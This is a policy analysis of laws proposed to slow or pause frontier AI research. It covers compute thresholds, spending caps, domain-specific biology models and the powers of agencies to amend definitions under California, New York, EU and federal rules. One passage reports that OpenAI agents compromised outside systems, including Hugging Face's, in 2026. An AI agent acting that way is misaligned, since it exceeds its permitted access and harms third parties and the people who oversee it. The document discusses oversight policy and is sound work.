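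They recommend removing or revising the exemption. Removing it from the cap and the delay seems right, because a company large enough to be covered can do important research with models of any size. It would still need to have trained a model above 10^25 FLOP, which would exclude most other businesses. But the spending test should then count all research on general-purpose models, or companies could avoid coverage by keeping most of their models small.

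Outsourcing is another way around the limits. A start-up could use a large developer's newest model for AI research on the day of its release, and the start-up's work would not count towards the developer's cap. Lifland and colleagues worry that the developer would end up with the results. It might buy the research, hire the researchers or acquire the start-up. Legislators could count any research that a developer pays for as its own, including the work of a start-up it later acquires. They could not easily stop the developer from reading what start-ups publish, but its rivals could read that too.

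Enforcement would be weak at first. The bill would not require independent checks of the monthly reports until October 2028, 18 months after the cap begins, and the regulator would have no power of its own to audit companies until then. Developers could also choose how to count their operations, so a company with several kinds of chips could assign research to the chips on which its chosen method recorded the least computing.

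The fines could reach $1 million per violation per day or a percentage of global revenue, whichever is higher, but the percentage is left blank. That number matters a great deal. At $1 million a day, a single violation lasting a year would cost $365 million, which a company that spends many billions on research might pay to keep its lead. The attorney general could also ask a court to order the company to comply, which may deter violations better than the fine.

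### Narrow models in large and small companies

Under a pause on training, the distinction between general and domain-specific models determines whether a particular run may start. SB 27 uses a developer test instead, so the distinction helps determine which companies the law covers and which of their work counts as frontier research.

A large laboratory's protein model would probably not count towards its cap. SB 27 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The largest biology-specific models have used at most a fifth of that, and a model that produces only proteins is unlikely to be a foundation model. However, if a laboratory develops a new training method on proteins and then uses it in a chat model, that work should count. Otherwise, laboratories could use biology models to do general research outside the cap.

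The protein model could still raise the company's limit on frontier research by adding to its total computing. Suppose the cap is 40 percent of the total, so a company that uses 100 units of computing may use 40 for frontier research. If it adds 25 units of protein work that count toward the total, it may use 50. A company could therefore speed up its general models by expanding its biology division. Legislators could prevent this by excluding narrow research from both the total and the amount counted as frontier research.

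The waiting period could delay work that is not frontier AI research. A laboratory's own biologists might want to use its newest general model to design proteins, which is not on the list of permitted uses that Lifland and colleagues give. If the final law treated that list as complete, the biologists would have to wait, while a drug company that rented the same model could start at once. The law would do better to prohibit only AI research during the delay.

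These proposals do not cover a small biology company, because it won't spend $1 billion on frontier AI research and its models will be too small and too narrow. Neither SB 27 nor the Carnegie wording would cover a drug company that spent $2 billion a year on protein models. That is appropriate for a law against recursive self-improvement, since a model that designs proteins does not design better AI. Stopping work on such models would delay medicines without slowing the research that worries Amodei.

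The result is harder to defend if the law is also meant to prevent biological attacks. Suppose a large laboratory and a company with forty employees train identical protein models. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that covered developers might have to disclose dangerous abilities in any of their models, so only the laboratory would have to report its protein model. The small company's model is just as dangerous, and may be more so if the company has fewer people to guard it or publishes it for anyone to download.

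The proposed separate rules for biology developers would work only if there were few such developers, and there are many. Lowering the spending threshold far enough to cover them would also cover thousands of ordinary software companies. Rules on sensitive biological data and DNA order screening would apply to small companies and large laboratories regardless of how much they spend on research.

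## Who moves the line as models change

Any threshold in a pause or slowdown law will need to change as models do. California adopted a threshold of 10^26 FLOP in September 2025, and in December 2026 a legislator introduced a bill to lower it to 10^25. A legislature can make such changes itself, ask officials for regular advice, let an agency amend the definition, or let a regulator add and exempt individual models. The quicker methods leave more to the judgement of a few officials, which is a greater concern when those officials can stop a company's research.

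### Numbers fixed in statute

A threshold written into a statute gives developers certainty, because no official can change it to favour or punish a particular company. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* adds that a statute has more democratic legitimacy than a regulation and is harder to challenge in court. The main disadvantage is delay, because changing the threshold requires a new vote. Companies that benefit from an outdated threshold can lobby to keep it or plan training runs that stop just below it.

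Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature each year on whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and the two categories of developer. Its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. A July 2025 version of the bill would have let the attorney general change the definition of a large developer by regulation. The final law leaves that decision to the legislature, which can ignore the department's advice.

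Reviews also need evidence, and SB 53's reporting duties could supply some. Ziosi (2026) writes in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, that policymakers who act too early may entrench rules that don't work, but those who wait leave society exposed to serious risks. A yearly review makes early mistakes easier to correct if the legislature acts on it.

### Letting an agency amend the definition

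An agency can usually act faster than a legislature and knows more about the technology. The law can give it narrow or broad power. In the final version of SB 1047, California's Government Operations Agency would have set the compute threshold from 2027, and the original threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have stayed in force until it did. But the agency could not have changed the requirement that training cost more than $100 million. At mid-2024 prices, $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. If prices had halved, a training run would have needed about 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP to be covered, even if the agency had lowered the compute threshold.

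Executive Order 14110 gave the Commerce Department a much broader power, to define and regularly update the "technical conditions" for reporting. A broad power lets an agency replace a measure that has stopped working. US export controls on supercomputers in the 1990s show why an agency may need to do this. The controls set a threshold based on how many operations a machine could theoretically perform each second, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly as ordinary computers improved. Eventually the measure itself became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*.

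Agencies can still be slow. A US federal agency normally has to publish a proposed change, take comments, respond to them and then wait 30 to 60 days before the rule takes effect. The process can take from several months to several years, and a White House review of economically important rules typically adds several more months. If the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold a year, a threshold proposed at the start of a two-year process would be nine times too high by the end.

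Agencies can skip some rulemaking steps for "good cause". The Commerce Department's export-control bureau did so in October 2023, when it waived the usual 30-day wait for a rule on selling advanced AI chips to China. Congress can also shorten the process or set a deadline for the final rule.

Courts may limit how a federal agency uses its power. Until 2024, they generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. In 2011, for example, a court let the Department of Energy treat motors of up to three horsepower as "small electric motors", over manufacturers' objection that anything above one horsepower was too powerful to be small. The Supreme Court ended that deference in *Loper Bright*, so courts now decide for themselves which reading is better. An agency that read "frontier model" to include much smaller models could face a similar dispute.

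A pause would also be open to challenge under the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a matter of great economic or political significance. The Supreme Court used the doctrine in 2022 to strike down a rule on carbon dioxide emissions from power plants. The Institute for Law and AI's paper describes a hypothetical federal licensing law under which an agency has always used a compute threshold. Years later, a new kind of AI becomes highly capable with little compute, and the agency adds a capability test to cover it. A court might reject the change even though the law allowed the agency to update its technical conditions.

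Congress could reduce this risk by listing the measures an agency may use, such as compute, test results and types of training data, and stating that the agency may use them to stop development. These doctrines apply to federal agencies. A California agency would face similar arguments under state law, but the result could differ.

### The EU's procedure

The EU's AI Act combines a fixed threshold with ways to exempt models above it and add models below it. Articles 51 and 52 set out the procedure:

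1. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks if its general-purpose model passes 10^25 FLOP, or if it learns that the model will pass it. The law presumes that such a model poses systemic risk.
2. With the notice, the developer may argue that this model is an exception because of its specific characteristics.
3. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, it rejects them and the presumption stands.
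4. The Commission can also designate a general-purpose model below the threshold. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.
5. A developer can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, but it needs new reasons. If the Commission refuses, the developer must wait another six months.
6. The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. The European Parliament and the Council normally have three months to block it.

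The rebuttal protects developers of large but harmless models. But the developer has most of the evidence and can choose which tests to run and report. The Act reduces the incentive to submit weak arguments, because filing a rebuttal does not in itself remove the developer's duties. If a pause law suspended the ban while a rebuttal was pending, every company would have a reason to file one.

Designation makes it harder for developers to avoid the rules by training just below the compute threshold. A distilled model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the threshold, could still match much larger models, and the Commission could designate it. US state laws have no equivalent. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares frontier rules up to June 2026 and finds that the EU's rules cover more models and more risks than any US state law.

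Officials who designate models might single out a company for political reasons. The Act limits their discretion by listing seven criteria in Annex XIII, including the model's parameters, training data, compute, benchmark results, and numbers of business and individual users. A regulator enforcing a pause on training could not use all of these criteria, since an untrained model has no users or test results. It would have to rely mainly on the planned data and compute, which would make its decisions easier to dispute.

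### From SB 53 to AB 1

In July 2026, less than a year after SB 53 became law, OpenAI agents compromised outside systems, including Hugging Face's. Pho reported that the state considered the incident below the law's reporting threshold. But the page introducing Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's new bill, the *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), calls it "unclear" whether this or any other incident of the past year met that threshold.

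The most likely reason is SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. It includes loss of control of a frontier model only if somebody dies or is injured, so it probably excludes a break-in that harmed only computer systems. Sam McCandlish blamed the compute threshold, but if the definition does exclude such a break-in, lowering the threshold would not have been enough by itself.

On 18 September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). Four outside experts advised on the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which the state published on 18 November. The governor's announcement is more about what the state should be able to do than about how large a model must be to be covered. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing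 both during training and before release, and be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

If standards applied to all companies, a compute threshold would matter less, since a company could not avoid the standards by training a smaller model. Universal coverage may be reasonable for basic safety duties, but a pause that applied to everyone would stop thousands of harmless projects. A state with shutdown powers still needs to specify which models those powers cover.

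AB 1, which Bauer-Kahan introduced on 7 December, would rewrite SB 53. According to Mowshowitz, it lowers the compute threshold to 10^25 FLOP. It also changes the test for the strictest duties and the rules on incidents:

| | SB 53 | AB 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold for a frontier model | 10^26 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| Extra test for a large frontier developer | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Over $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development |
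| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 24 hours, or one hour if there is an imminent danger to life |
| Power to stop a model | None | Emergency orders, including suspension of training, use or release |

The bill would also expand the definition of a reportable incident to cover the loss-of-control incidents of summer 2026. Washenko (2026), in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, notes that the bill would extend the state's rules to more companies and to model development. A start-up that spends $200 million a year on frontier research and has trained a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP is outside SB 53 but would be a large frontier developer under AB 1. A laboratory that spent $3 billion a year but kept every model below 10^25 FLOP would still not be covered.

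AB 1 would cut the threshold tenfold, from 10^26 to 10^25, which is more than recent progress alone would require. On a cautious estimate, the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, so it would have fallen about 3.6-fold in the 14 months between SB 53 and AB 1. The rest of the cut makes up for a threshold that was probably too high from the start. But at the same rate, 10^25 would be as outdated by early 2029 as 10^26 is now. If AB 1 passes, the legislature will probably have to revisit the threshold within a couple of years.

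The politics currently favour a change. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *Policy can still work on short timelines* (2026), Xavier Becerra, who won the November election to succeed Newsom, has promised to work with the legislature from January to implement the report's recommendations. SB 27, the companion bill on slowing research, uses the same compute threshold but a much higher spending test. If the legislature amends the two bills separately, their compute thresholds could diverge.

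### New York and Congress

New York changed its definition even faster. The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and the governor signed it in December. By March 2026, amendments had dropped the act's $100 million cost requirement and its coverage of distilled models, which had applied if the computing for the distillation cost more than $5 million.

The changes added some large training runs to the Act's coverage and removed some distilled models. At 2024 prices, a run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP cost about $84 million in computing, and a distilled model that took 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million. The original Act would have covered only the distilled model, while the amended one covers only the larger run. Matching California makes compliance simpler for companies, but both states' laws now exclude the same distilled models.

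*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the think tank American Enterprise Institute, reviews the laws in California, New York and Illinois. It supports transparency as a starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. A transparency law must still specify who has to publish information.

The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft bill in Congress with the same threshold as California's current law, would override state laws on AI model development for three years after enactment, Newsweek reports. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, an ability that took 10^26 FLOP at the start of that period would take only about 3.7 × 10^24 by the end. California could not lower its own threshold to compensate, so the federal law would need to give an agency the power to lower the federal one.

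Hashim and colleagues report that a revised version of another federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would instead set a "federal floor", a minimum that would presumably let states go further. States could then keep experimenting with lower thresholds, although a company might face a different one in each state. For a slowdown, those differences may be worth accepting while nobody knows the right threshold.

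### Changing the threshold during a pause

Under a pause, an official could stop training runs by lowering the threshold or let them start again by raising it. Companies would spend heavily to influence these decisions, and some would try to have a rival's model covered. A government could also use the power to punish a company it disliked.

In June 2026, Anthropic took two models offline because of an export-control directive that, according to CSIS, blocked access for people who are not US citizens. Officials may have had good reasons, but without a published standard, neither Anthropic nor its competitors could judge whether the government had treated Anthropic fairly.

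A pause law should therefore state what evidence justifies changing which models it covers. An agency could lower a compute threshold, for example, if independent tests showed that several models below it had a listed dangerous ability. It could raise the threshold if models above it repeatedly passed the same tests, including tests of their safeguards. The agency should publish its reasons, though it might have to keep details of a dangerous ability secret.

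An agency may need to lower the threshold within days of a discovery that makes smaller models dangerous, but emergency changes can become permanent if nobody has to revisit them. An emergency reduction could expire after 90 days unless the agency confirmed it through the normal process. The agency should also have to answer a developer's request for an exemption by a fixed date. If it misses that date, the developer should be able to go to court, but the exemption should not be granted automatically, because companies could then get exemptions by overwhelming the agency with requests.

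Appeals would have to be much faster than the EU's reassessments. A leading company's releases in 2026 are typically 49 days apart, so a six-month wait is longer than three of those gaps. A developer renting 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each would lose $288 million if a stopped run left them idle during a 60-day appeal. The run should still stay stopped during the appeal, because a later ruling cannot undo training that has already produced a dangerous model. A small panel with technical expertise and access to secret evidence could hear the first appeal within weeks, and a court could hear any further appeal.

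The agency could apply a lower threshold to any training run that had not begun when it published the proposal, so that companies don't rush to start large runs before the threshold takes effect. For runs already under way, it could require tests of the partly trained model before deciding whether they may continue.

The law also needs a way for models to leave the covered category. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* discusses a definition based on what regulators do not yet understand. American chemical law similarly requires a licence for a "new" substance, and the Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of known substances. A model could likewise stop counting as frontier once regulators understood its abilities and risks. This would suit a pause meant to gain time for research, but an agency could prolong the pause by failing to study the models, so the agency would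 need a deadline and enough staff to meet it. If research showed that a model was dangerous, the law should keep restricting it for that reason.

### Adding domain-specific models later

No existing procedure would easily let a regulator add a dangerous protein or genomic model. This is usually because the definition requires a model to be general, and changing the compute threshold does not remove that requirement.

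The Department of Technology's annual review under SB 53 is meant to keep the definition of a frontier model focused on foundation models at the frontier. Even if the legislature lowered the threshold to 10^24, a model trained only on proteins would probably remain outside the law, because it would not count as a foundation model. The legislature could add a separate category for biology, but only by ordinary amendment. If AB 1's emergency orders apply only to frontier developers, they would not cover most biology laboratories either.

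SB 1047 had no generality requirement, but its $100 million cost requirement would have excluded biological models even if an agency had lowered the compute threshold. The computing to train Evo 2, one such model, cost only about $1.4 million at 2024 prices.

In the EU, Annex XIII requires the Commission to consider a model's types of input and output, such as biological sequences. But the Commission can designate only general-purpose models, so it could apply this criterion to a chat model that also designs proteins, and probably not to a model that only designs proteins. The developer of a narrow model could challenge a designation on that ground alone, however dangerous the model was. Changing the 10^25 threshold by delegated act would not bring narrow models into scope, because the threshold also applies only to general-purpose models.

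The power in Executive Order 14110 was broad enough to cover biological models, and the order's interim rule covered them. The Commerce Department left them out of its proposed permanent rule. A broad power lets an agency add domain-specific models quickly, but also drop them without a vote.

A legislature that wants to keep this option open could create a second list for domain-specific models, with its own criteria, such as training on sensitive pathogen data or a test result showing a specific dangerous ability. The agency could add a class of models after consulting biologists, and developers would have the same rights of appeal as under the general pause. The agency should name the ability or data that justifies each entry, so that a listing for pathogen design does not cover every model trained on proteins. The list should also allow milder measures than a halt, such as controlled access,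 because an agency that could only stop research would find it hard to act against a tool that also helps to make vaccines.
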